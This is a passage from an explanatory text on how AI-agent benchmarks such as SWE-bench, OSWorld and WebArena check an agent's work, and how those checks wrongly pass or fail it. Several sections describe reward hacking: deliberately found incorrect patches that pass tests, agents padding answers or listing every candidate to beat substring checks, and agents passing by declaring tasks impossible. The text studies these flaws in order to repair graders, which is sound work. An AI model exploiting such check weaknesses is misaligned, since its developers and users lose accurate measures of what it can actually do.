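An agent with $q = 0.9$ has an expected partial score of 90% however long the task is. It completes 48% of tasks with seven conditions, about the average in OpenComputer, and only 6% of tasks with 27, about the average in OSWorld 2.0. Real conditions aren't independent. If they were, an agent with a partial score of 54.8% would almost never complete a task with 27 of them. Still, adding conditions lowers the completion rate, even if the agent is just as likely to meet each one.

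A fractional reward like OpenComputer's gives an agent that missed one formula a higher score than an agent that never opened the file, while all-or-nothing grading fails both. The fraction also gives a training algorithm a way to distinguish between attempts at a hard task when all of them fail.

Partial credit also limits the damage from a faulty condition. In one OpenComputer task, the agent has to import three images into the photo program darktable, tag them and rate them. One agent did this correctly but lost four of the ten conditions because the checker looked for the tag names in the wrong one of darktable's two database files. Its reward was 0.6 instead of 1, and it would have been 0 under all-or-nothing grading.

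Wei and colleagues found this bug by comparing the checker's verdicts with a language model's and investigating the disagreements. On 450 simple tasks, they traced 76 disagreements to the checker, and an automated procedure repaired 68 of them. On a separate set of 120 tasks, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with human reviewers from 85.2% to 94.1%.

Partial credit can also reward an agent for conditions that held before it started. Another OpenComputer task asks the agent to turn a piano solo into a quartet by adding three string parts. Wei and colleagues list nine of its conditions, including that the original file still exists and that the music still has four measures in 4/4 time. An agent that did nothing would meet both and earn 2/9 of the credit on this list. These conditions help protect against damage, but they work better as gates, which should earn nothing when met and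 reduce the reward to zero when broken. Developers can identify them by running an agent that does nothing and checking which conditions pass.

Equal weights cause a related problem. In the commission task, making two headers bold can count as much as getting the formulas right, so an agent can raise its reward by doing the easy parts of many tasks and finishing none. The reversed ranking in OpenComputer also occurs among stronger agents. With batched actions on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

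The value of partial work to a user depends on the task. A report with one missing chart may still be useful, but an expense claim that the agent filled in perfectly and never submitted is not. A benchmark should therefore report the completion rate alongside any partial score. For training, partial credit makes the most sense when the conditions are real steps toward the goal and the agent can't meet most of them with little effort.

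### How SWE-bench decides that an issue is resolved

The most widely used check on files is the unit test, a short program that runs part of a code base and compares the result with an expected value. SWE-bench is a 2023 benchmark that uses such tests to score coding agents. Each task comes from a real bug report or feature request (an "issue") in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's developers had already resolved the issue with a code change, usually submitted with new tests, and that change serves as the reference solution.

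The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the change. It doesn't see the tests. Once it has finished, the benchmark applies its code change, or patch, and runs two sets of tests, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes:

- Tests that fail on the original code and pass once someone has fixed the issue correctly. Researchers call this set $F$, for "fail to pass".
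- Regression tests that pass both before and after the fix, to detect damage to other features. This set is $P$, for "pass to pass".

The agent resolves the issue only if every test passes:

$$r = \prod_{t \in F} t(\text{patched code}) \cdot \prod_{t \in P} t(\text{patched code}),$$

where $t$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An agent that does nothing scores 0 because the tests in $F$ fail on the original code. The tests in $P$ act as gates of the kind described above.

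This design takes little work because the projects' developers had already written the tests. But they wrote them to confirm one change, which they could read, not to judge every possible solution to the issue. OpenAI found that many tasks in the original benchmark had overly specific tests or vague descriptions, and that some had tests that could fail because of the operating system or Python version. In 2024, it had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

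### Wrong patches that pass

Tests can only catch errors in the situations they cover. Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a package for drawing charts. The issue is that a function for fitting a curve to pairs of x and y values fails when some values are missing. A correct fix ignores any pair with a missing value. The test deletes x and y from the same rows, so it never covers a pair with only one value missing. One agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it would raise an error on data with a single missing y.

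Estimates of how often wrong patches pass vary with the agents and with how thoroughly researchers check. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 agent, which found that 12.75% were wrong and still passed. It also cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, which found that an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a 2026 audit, examines instead whether someone can deliberately fool the tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report its main results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors. An attacker allowed repeated attempts found a known-incorrect patch that passed on 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and a single attempt was enough on 18.4%. On R2E-Gym, another set of coding tasks, the figure was at least 25.0%.

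The 28.5% is a share of tasks, so it doesn't mean that 28.5% of leaderboard passes are wrong. An agent trying to fix the issue may never write the patch the attacker found. The figure is more worrying for training, where an agent that comes across such a patch receives full reward.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had language models repair test suites by adding tests that the wrong patches should fail, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective. Most of the new tests failed on the reference patch, so using them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. In the cleanest comparison, which covered eight tasks with known exploits, a model judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

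Eight tasks are too few to establish how well models write tests in general, and some of the audit's other repair runs were faulty. In one run, the new tests targeted wrong patches, most of which differed from the ones the auditors had verified. A script for confirming the repairs also applied only the parts of a patch that fitted and ran the tests anyway. The remedy takes little work. Before adding a test, its author should check that the reference patch passes it and the complete wrong patch fails it.

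That procedure can still allow tests that are too strict, because the reference is only one correct patch. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified that rejected 19.78% of previously passing patches, which reordered the leaderboard. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that they first had to inspect all 500 tasks by hand. In 53 tasks, they found new tests that required behavior specific to the reference patch, which they revised or removed before the main evaluation.

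### Right patches that fail

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found the opposite error. OpenAI's own page lists the finding as "Tests reject correct solutions", although some secondary accounts say the flawed tests mostly passed wrong patches.

The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks:

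| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the implementation that the issue doesn't specify ("narrow" tests) | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the issue doesn't mention ("wide" tests) | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

Tests can reject correct work when they are too narrow or too wide. In a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests are too narrow because they import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the issue. If an agent fixes the issue without creating a function of that name, every test in the file fails with an import error. In a task from the mathematics package sympy, the tests are too wide. The original change fixed three issues in one function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

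The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed. The roughly 82 flawed tasks it found are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 it didn't audit may contain more. The choice of tasks also explains why this audit found tests that were too strict, while the search for exploits found tests that were too lax. Tasks that models keep failing are more likely to have overly strict tests than overly lax ones. A benchmark can have many errors of both kinds, and a single task can have both.

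Overly strict tests also reward agents for having seen the answer. If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

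OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher marked 200 tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 249. This time OpenAI reports both tests that were too strict and tests that covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, low coverage was the flaw that the engineers picked most often. The agent-assisted review put that share at only 4.1%.

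Tests in training sets can also reject correct patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. Two language models looked for test conditions that might reject a correct patch. For each condition they flagged, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference in that detail, then ran the tests. The audit concluded that the tests reject correct patches in 1,091 tasks, or 48%, and both models agreed on 963 of these. Running the tests confirmed the rejections, but whether each alternative patch was a reasonable reading of the issue is still the models' judgment.

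In this case, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the tests for nearly every task. They added the missing requirements to the issue, such as the name that a new function must have. This makes a strict test fair without weakening it. The repair is difficult because the added text must not give away the solution and the revised task has to pass the same audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempts met both conditions.

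## Checking URLs, page elements and written answers

Many web tasks leave no new record or file behind. If a user asks an agent to open a page or look up a phone number, the check has to rely on the URL where the agent stopped, the text on a page, or the agent's written answer. A program can easily compare two strings, but it can misjudge the result because different strings can mean the same thing, and a string that contains the right words can still be a wrong answer.

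Zhou and colleagues built WebArena's checks from a handful of functions:

- Exact match passes a string only if it is identical to the reference. One task asks which customer has the most cancellations, and the agent has to answer "Samantha Jones" and nothing else.
- Must-include passes any string that contains the reference. In a task that asks for the name and email address behind a phone number, the answer must contain "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", in any wording.
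- Fuzzy match asks a language model, originally GPT-4, whether the answer means the same as the reference. Zhou and colleagues use it when answers can take many forms, as in a comparison of walking and driving times.
- A URL match compares the address of the agent's last page with a reference address.
- A locator script fetches content from the site, such as the text of a page element. Exact match or must-include then compares that content with the reference.

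### URLs that differ but show the same page

One WebArena task reads "Checkout merge requests assigned to me". A merge request is a proposed code change that is waiting for someone to accept it, and byteblaze is the user's account name on the code-hosting site. Leaving out the host name, the reference URL is:

```
/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze
```

The part after the question mark is the query, a list of parameters that determine what the site shows. Without this parameter, the page might also list other people's merge requests. Zhou and colleagues apply exact match to the URL. A more forgiving check could first put both URLs into a standard form:

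```python
from urllib.parse import urlsplit, parse_qsl

IGNORED = {"session_id", "timestamp"}
DEFAULTS = {("state", "opened")}

def normalize(url):
    parts = urlsplit(url)
    query = [(name, value) for name, value in parse_qsl(parts.query)
             if name not in IGNORED and (name, value) not in DEFAULTS]
    return parts.netloc.lower(), parts.path.rstrip("/"), sorted(query)

def check(final_url, status, reference):
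    return status == 200 and normalize(final_url) == normalize(reference)
```

The status is the number a web server sends with each page, such as 200 for success, 404 for a page that doesn't exist and 500 for a server failure. For the table below, we assume that the site shows open merge requests by default, that it also accepts an account number as a filter, and that byteblaze's account number is 42.

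| How the episode ends | Correct verdict | Exact match | Normalized check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing slash: `/merge_requests/?assignee_username=byteblaze` | pass | fail | pass |
| Extra `state=opened`, before or after the username | pass | fail | pass |
| Extra `session_id=9f3` | pass | fail | pass |
| Extra `state=closed` | fail | fail | fail |
| Same list through another filter: `/merge_requests?assignee_id=42` | pass | fail | fail |
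| Agent opens the right list, then returns to the home page | fail | fail | fail |
| Right URL, but the server returns an error page | fail | pass | fail |

Exact match gets two of the seven right. The normalized check gets six, but each of its rules can go wrong on some site:

- Ignoring a trailing slash is nearly always safe, although a server can return different pages for the two addresses.
- Ignoring the order of parameters fails if a parameter appears twice and the site uses only the last value.
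- Ignoring named parameters is safe only if the author has confirmed that they don't affect the page. A tempting shortcut is to ignore every parameter that isn't in the reference, but that would pass the list of closed merge requests.
- Dropping a parameter that states the default works until the site's default changes. Some sites also remember each user's last choice.
- Requiring status 200 catches most failed pages. But some sites send an error message or a login form with status 200, so the check should also look for something that only the right page contains.

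Rules for tidying URLs can't establish that account 42 is byteblaze. The author could add the second address to a list of accepted ones, or compare the merge requests on the page with the expected ones. Comparing the page's contents also works for filters the author didn't think of.

Must-include is a poor way to make URL checks more lenient. It would pass a list filtered by the username byteblaze2, since that URL contains the whole reference. WebArena's forum task has the same weakness, because a post in a forum called "nycfood" would also satisfy the test for "/f/nyc".

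Whether an agent should pass if it finds the right page and then leaves depends on the task. If the user wants to see a list, the agent needs to stop on the page that shows it, but if the user only needs a fact from the page, it doesn't matter where the agent goes afterwards. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, part of the documentation for WebArena Verified, describes a setting that lets the task's author either require the last page visit to match or accept any matching visit. Accepting any visit risks passing an agent that opened the right page by chance and never recognized it.

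The same tool can ignore chosen parameters, compare dates in a query as dates rather than text, and require status 200. It can also check which page the agent came from, such as whether it reached the checkout from the shopping cart. An agent that typed the checkout address directly would then fail, so this condition makes sense only if the route is part of the task.

### Reading an element of a page

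For WebArena's forum task, the locator script is a line of JavaScript that returns the text of the page element with the class name "submission__inner". ServiceNow abandoned such scripts partly because they break when a page changes, as happened with OSWorld's scripts. The risk is smaller for WebArena, whose self-hosted sites change only when someone updates them.

A script that reads the agent's open browser tab could pass unfinished work, because a post that the agent has typed but not submitted is visible there. WebArena's check avoids this by loading the new post's own page. Zhou and colleagues also allow a database query or an API call to locate the content being checked. A page element is better evidence when the task concerns what the user will see, such as whether a shop displays a discounted price.

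Some tasks end with text that exists only in the browser, such as a message that the agent should draft but not send, so there is no saved page to load. The developers of the Baya agent removed such tasks from their evaluation because they considered them impossible to grade.

### Written answers in the wrong form

Text answers cause similar problems. The table applies exact match and must-include to possible answers to the question about cancellations, for which the reference is "Samantha Jones":

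| Agent's answer | Correct verdict | Exact match | Must-include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samantha Jones | pass | pass | pass |
| The customer is Samantha Jones. | pass | fail | pass |
| Jones, Samantha | pass | fail | fail |
| Samantha Jones, Sean Miller or Ana Ruiz | fail | fail | pass |
| It isn't Samantha Jones. | fail | fail | pass |
| (empty) | fail | fail | fail |

Exact match produces only false negatives here, while must-include produces mostly false positives. WebArena uses exact match for this question, so a correct answer written as a full sentence would fail. Must-include is even less reliable when the reference answer is short. If the correct answer is 5, must-include also accepts 15 and 250.

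Zhu and colleagues' checklist covers whether a substring check handles negation and whether an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. They found that WebArena's substring check ignores irrelevant content, so an agent could pass by copying everything on a page, much like the agent that printed τ-bench's database.

One remedy is to specify the format in the instruction. Zhu and colleagues count an answer that breaks a stated format as a real failure, and adding "give only the name" to the same question would make exact match much fairer. Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this in *WebChoreArena*, a set of 532 longer tasks on WebArena's sites. Where they want an exact match, they tell the agent to provide the answer "without any additional words". The score then partly measures whether the agent follows formatting instructions. This is useful to measure for a program that passes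 answers on to other software, but it matters much less for an assistant that talks to people.

### Letting a language model compare answers

Must-include doesn't check which fact belongs to which label. In the task that compares travel times, the reference answers are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min". A check that looked only for the two times would pass an agent that swapped them and fail one that wrote "2:58". Zhou and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 for this comparison, and they report that a language model can do it almost perfectly.

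Zhu and colleagues found a case where the model judged an answer incorrectly. The task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, and the judge accepted this even though the total is 53 minutes. Zhu and colleagues also criticize WebArena for using a model judge without establishing its accuracy or consistency, which seems to conflict with the test that Zhou and colleagues report. Both could be partly right, since a model that reliably recognizes "2:58" as "2h58min" may still fail to add two durations before comparing them.

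Ordinary code could have handled this case by converting each duration to minutes, adding them and comparing the total with 63, as long as the answer was in a form the code could parse.

### Tasks marked impossible

Some WebArena tasks have no solution. One asks for a shop's contact number, which the site doesn't provide. The reference answer for these tasks is "N/A", and the agent should give an equivalent response. Zhou and colleagues report separate success rates for possible and impossible tasks, and these rates imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible.

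An agent that answered "N/A" to everything would therefore score 4.4%, close to the 5.05% that Google's text-bison-001 achieved in the original experiments. Zhu and colleagues found that the model judge also accepted an empty reply on these tasks.

Zhou and colleagues' results also show how readily an agent can pass tasks by saying they can't be done. When they told GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible, it passed 28 of the 36 impossible tasks but wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the possible ones. Those 28 tasks made up 29% of its 95 passes. Without the instruction, it passed only 16 impossible tasks but 101 possible ones, compared with 67 when it had the instruction.

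Sometimes the reference answer itself is questionable. Miyai and colleagues describe a WebArena task to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The benchmark marks the task as impossible because the shop can't sort by rating and the category has too many products. An agent that bought a product with a 100% rating failed, although most users would probably have been satisfied. Citing earlier reviews, Miyai and colleagues say that about 20% of WebArena tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors, which a better matching function can't fix.

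### How much the flaws changed WebArena scores

Zhu and colleagues estimate that letting agents list every answer and relying on an unvalidated judge together inflated WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. They describe their OSWorld and KernelBench figures as absolute differences, but don't specify whether this range is absolute or relative. For an agent with a reported score of 50%, the corrected score would be between 44.8% and 48.6% if the range is in percentage points, and between 47.5% and 49.3% if it is relative to the true score.

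Neither version of the estimate can be subtracted from every agent's score, because an agent that quotes long passages may gain a lot from a lax substring check, while one that answers in a few words has little to gain. The estimate also covers only errors in the agent's favor. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) examined four runs of 165 tasks and found that the evaluator had failed 9 to 14 correct episodes in each run, or 5.5 to 8.5% of the tasks. WebArena's checks may well have understated more scores than they inflated.

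### WebArena Verified

*WebArena Verified* (2025) keeps WebArena's sites but revises its tasks and checks. El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that didn't match the instructions. They also replaced substring matching with comparisons that depend on the type of data.

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* demonstrates the new comparison on a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent must return structured data with a month and a count in each entry. The example answer mixes abbreviated and full month names: "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The check converts these to full month names and the counts to numbers, then requires an exact match. The results file shows the answer before and after conversion, so a developer can tell whether the agent or the conversion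 caused a failure.

This fixes most of the format errors in the Samantha Jones table. The name has its own field, so a sentence around it no longer matters, and a list of candidates fails because the check accepts only one value. But whoever writes the check has to choose the right type. A date such as 03/04/2023 means March 4 in the United States and April 3 in Britain, and a check written for one convention will misread the date if the agent uses the other.

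Comparing answers by type also allowed ServiceNow to remove the model judge, as its *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes. If an answer has a natural structure, the instruction now specifies that structure. The developers rewrote questions that were too open for this. For example, one task used to ask for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences, and now asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer.

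The new question has a definite answer, but the agent only has to filter reviews by rating to find it. The old question required the agent to read the reviews and recognize a complaint, which might appear in a four-star review. The change makes the verdicts more reliable, but the benchmark covers less of what people ask assistants to do.

#### Operation types and status codes

The agent also has to report what kind of work it did (retrieving data, changing something or navigating to a page) and how the work ended. In ServiceNow's example, an agent should retrieve data but only opens the page where the data is. WebArena's original check passed this episode because it tested only whether the agent had reached the page, but the new check fails it.

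This helps only if the instruction makes the kind of work clear. "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" could mean opening the list or reporting what is in it, and an agent that chose the wrong label would fail either way. A similar task in the new edition reads "Open my todos page", which is clearer.

For impossible tasks, the agent must return a specific error code instead of "N/A". The codes cover information that doesn't exist, actions that the site doesn't allow, missing permissions, invalid data and unknown errors. ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* argues that this makes a guess unlikely to succeed, with a chance of about one in M for M codes. With these five codes, the chance would be 20%, but only if the codes are equally common. An agent that answers "not found" to every question will still pass the impossible ones where that is the correct code, unless the task also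 checks which pages the agent visited.

The codes overlap too. In ServiceNow's examples, a user who lacks the administrator role needed to delete a project gets "permission denied", while a user whose role can't open the billing page gets "action not allowed". An agent could reasonably choose either code in both cases, but the check requires an exact match.

#### Network traffic in place of page elements

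WebArena Verified records each address the browser requests, the type of request, any data sent and the server's status code. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task has one check on the agent's structured answer and may have further checks on this record. Navigation tasks and tasks that change something usually have these further checks, while tasks that only retrieve data may not.

Researchers can regrade an episode later without running the websites. If someone finds a faulty check, they can correct it and recompute old scores from the saved files.

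But the record shows only requests, and ServiceNow acknowledges that it can't be used to check whether particular text appeared on the page or what the page loaded after it first opened. An error message sent with status 200, the code for success, can therefore still pass.

The same limit affects tasks that change something. El Hattami and colleagues describe their method as verifying the site's backend state, meaning the data stored on the server, but the documentation of the released version describes checks on the recorded traffic. For a new forum post, the expected response is status 302, which redirects the browser to another page. This is good evidence that the server accepted the post, but less direct than finding the post in the database.

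#### What the 11% means

El Hattami and colleagues report that the new edition "reduces false negatives by approximately 11%" for the one baseline agent they evaluated. The abstract doesn't give the number of false negatives before and after, so the 11% could be a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points.

Taken literally, the sentence describes a relative reduction. If the old checks had wrongly failed 100 episodes, the new ones would wrongly fail about 89. If the figure is instead in percentage points, the share of correct episodes marked as failures could have fallen from, say, 20% to 9%, a much larger improvement. The figure doesn't justify adding 11 points to an old WebArena score. It also doesn't measure false positives, which several of the changes were meant to reduce.

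According to the abstract, the smaller "Hard" edition has 137 tasks and cuts the cost of evaluation by 83%, which is the share of tasks left out. But the released version has 258 tasks, 68% fewer than the full edition.

### Grading an agent that has no final URL

All these URL and traffic checks assume that the agent uses a browser. Baya, the agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, writes a program that calls the sites' APIs and doesn't need a browser, so an episode may end with no open page and no final URL.

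For each task with a URL check, Baya's developers completed the navigation by hand, found content that appears only on the destination page, and required the agent to return it. For the merge-request task, the agent might have to return the titles of the requests assigned to byteblaze. An agent can then pass without a browser, and the result doesn't depend on which filter it uses. But this changes the task slightly, because a user who wanted the list open on the screen gets a text reply instead. The check also now has the problems of matching text.

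The developers also removed 42 of the 623 tasks that use a single site (6.7%), because they judged them to be ambiguous, underspecified or impossible for even a fully capable browser agent to complete reliably. They found these problems even though they were using instructions and answers that El Hattami and colleagues had already corrected. They also excluded 31 tasks that span several sites, leaving 581 single-site tasks.

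Baya completed 77.8% of these tasks on average across three language models, compared with 66.7% for an agent with both a browser and the APIs and 55.1% for an agent with only a browser. The two browser agents could pass a task under either the outcome checks or WebArena Verified's traffic checks. Baya didn't have this extra way to pass, so the difference in checks can't explain its lead.

Other groups have changed the tasks or the grading. *Web$hell* (2026) reports WebArena Verified scores on 789 tasks because its developers couldn't download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 need. *Surfer 2* (2025) uses the original 812 tasks, but its grading combines URL matching and a check for a required page element with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. The percentages from these papers and the Baya study aren't directly comparable, even though all three use WebArena's websites.

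## Finding correct work that the check rejects

Developers often discover a false negative by accident, when someone reads a failed episode and sees that the agent completed the task. An auditor looks for such cases deliberately, starting with solutions known to be correct and then reviewing a sample of real agents' episodes that were marked as failed.

### Solutions that ought to pass

The auditor first runs the check on the reference solution. If it fails, the auditor has to find out whether the check or the setup is at fault. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the checks of several benchmarks as part of a project on generating checks automatically. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more, and one task's environment didn't build. They attributed all 33 problems to their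 own setup and excluded those tasks, because a check that fails its own reference solution provides no information about other solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, they ran everything three times and dropped two tasks whose verdicts changed between runs.

A reference solution that passes shows only that the check accepts one way of doing the task. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for simulated robots that keeps a test case only if a scripted expert passes the check on it. In one task, the robot has to pick up two bottles, one with each arm. The check also requires both bottles to be at the center of the table, which the instruction doesn't mention. The expert passes, but a robot that lifts the bottles somewhere else fails. Across 142 tasks from three benchmarks, Song and colleagues confirmed 21 defects that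 make a check reject valid work, 15 of which were requirements missing from the instruction.

The auditor should therefore write several valid solutions that differ wherever the instruction leaves a choice. For Ana's mugs, one solution could order both mugs on one line, another could use two lines, and a third could first remove a wrong item from the basket. The auditor should write these from the instruction and any applicable policy before reading the check's code, because someone who has read the code may mistake its conditions for part of the task.

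Trivial variations on the reference solution are a weak way to find correct work that a check rejects. Zhang and colleagues added harmless steps, such as an extra lookup, to the reference solutions of 146 τ²-bench tasks, and no check rejected the result. But a comparison of databases ignores lookups, which don't change the data. It tends to reject a second valid end state, such as payment with the customer's other credit card, and adding a lookup doesn't produce one.

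They found many more errors when they varied the answer itself. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses one model judge for all 500 tasks they tested. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. On 100 tasks it rejected numbers that were 4% off, although its instructions allow 5%. On 25 tasks it gave less than full marks to a word-for-word copy of the reference answer.

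This part of the audit matters most when a language model wrote the check. The checks that Zhang and colleagues' own system wrote for Terminal-Bench accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In another case, the coding agent Claude Code had to write a check for a flight booking in τ²-bench without seeing the airline's policy. The customer wanted her full free baggage allowance. Claude Code looked through existing bookings, found no basic economy ticket with a bag, and required zero bags. The policy gives her one free bag as a silver member, so the check rejected a correct booking.

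### Reviewing a sample of failures

Agents find routes that no auditor thinks of, so the second half of the audit uses their failed episodes. A purely random sample may consist mostly of one agent's failures on one type of task, so it is better to draw a set number from each combination of agent and task type.

Two reviewers then label each episode independently. They need the instruction, the full trajectory with screenshots, and the end state if the benchmark saved it. They should not see the check's code or each other's labels. Ideally they shouldn't know the check's verdict either, which means mixing some passes into the sample. Each reviewer chooses one of four labels:

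- Real failure: the agent didn't accomplish the task.
- Check error: the agent accomplished the task and the check rejected it.
- Broken task: no agent could have passed, for instance because the reference answer is out of date or a website is down.
- Unclear: the saved evidence doesn't settle the question.

Some broken tasks are hard to recognize because the fault is in a tool that the benchmark supplies. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang's *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined 34 data-changing tools from four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, the tool for reserving a rental car includes the end time in its confirmation message but never stores it. A check of the stored end time would fail every correct agent, and nothing in the trajectory would look wrong. The tool should be fixed rather than the check, because loosening the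 check would hide the fault.

NIST, the US standards agency, suggests using language models to pick out transcripts for people to read. It found that the models did best when given concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore. An agent's own claim that a task is impossible is a less reliable guide. The UK's AI Security Institute found that several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and that about 30% of their messages contained some version of "The task can't be solved with the information provided". Such a message is a reason to look at the task, but the agent may have missed something.

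Human reviewers make mistakes too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful episodes from AgentRewardBench, a collection of human-labeled web-agent trajectories, and judged that eight had failed. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. In an audit of failures, a reviewer this lenient would blame the check for the agent's mistake. One safeguard is to accept the label "check error" only if the reviewer can point to evidence that the agent met each requirement in the instruction.

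### 150 failures from five benchmarks

Dong and colleagues reviewed the OSWorld-Verified failures as part of a larger audit of this kind. They took public trajectories from five benchmarks, alternating between agents so that none dominated, and kept only episodes the benchmarks had scored as failures. They used eight episodes to practice the labeling rules and audited the remaining 150.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labeled all 150 episodes. Their labels differed on 74, mostly about why the agent had failed, and their verdicts differed on only about 11. Two groups of people then independently labeled those 74 episodes and 30 on which the models had agreed. For these 104, Dong and colleagues used the people's label when the two groups agreed and a majority vote otherwise. For the other 46, they used the label that both models had given.

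| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Check errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 (3.5%) | 0 | 47 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 (21.7%) | 2 | 16 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) | 122 (81.3%) |

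Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%) were wrong because the agent either did the task or never had a chance to.

The problems differed by benchmark. WebArena's errors came from matching answers. In one episode, the agent correctly listed the five of a books forum's top ten posts that recommended a single book, but the check failed it. OSWorld's checks missed valid alternative solutions. VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on pictures, had three check errors. AssistantBench's problems came from the live web, where agents have to research its questions. An agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine, then a CAPTCHA from another.

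WorkArena had no check errors or broken tasks in this sample, which is consistent with its unusually explicit instructions. In a typical real failure there, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Across all five benchmarks, 36 of the 122 real failures involved repeating an action that had no effect. A script could easily flag these and leave reviewers more time for the doubtful cases, although Dong and colleagues haven't tested one.

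Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight check errors instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten. An audit that uses only text logs may therefore miss about 40% of the errors that the same reviewer would find with screenshots.

### What a small audit can establish

With 23 episodes from a benchmark, chance has a large effect on the result. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the data. If an auditor finds a share $\hat p$ of errors in $n$ episodes, the interval is

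$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For WebArena's 5 check errors in 23 failures, this gives a true rate anywhere from 10% to 42%. The audit therefore supports the conclusion that WebArena wrongly rejected a good deal of correct work, but it doesn't establish that close to a fifth of the failures were check errors. For VisualWebArena's 3 in 23, the range is 5% to 32%.

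The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down for WorkArena. With no errors in 24 episodes, it gives a range from 0% to 0%, as if the audit had proved the check perfect. The lower Wilson limit is also 0, but the upper limit is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{3.84}{24 + 3.84} \approx 14\%.$$

WorkArena's rate could therefore be as high as OSWorld's measured 14.0%. An auditor would need to review 73 failures and find no check errors to bring the upper limit down to 5%.

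The difference between WebArena and WorkArena is probably still real. If both had the same rate, all five errors would fall among WebArena's 23 episodes only about 2% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because WebArena and WorkArena have the highest and lowest rates of the five benchmarks.

For all 150 failures, Dong and colleagues give intervals of 10.4% to 22.0% for wrong failures, 6.7% to 16.6% for check errors and 2.3% to 9.3% for broken tasks. OSWorld supplied more than a third of the sample, but giving the five benchmarks equal weight would only lower the share of wrong failures from 15.3% to 14.8%.

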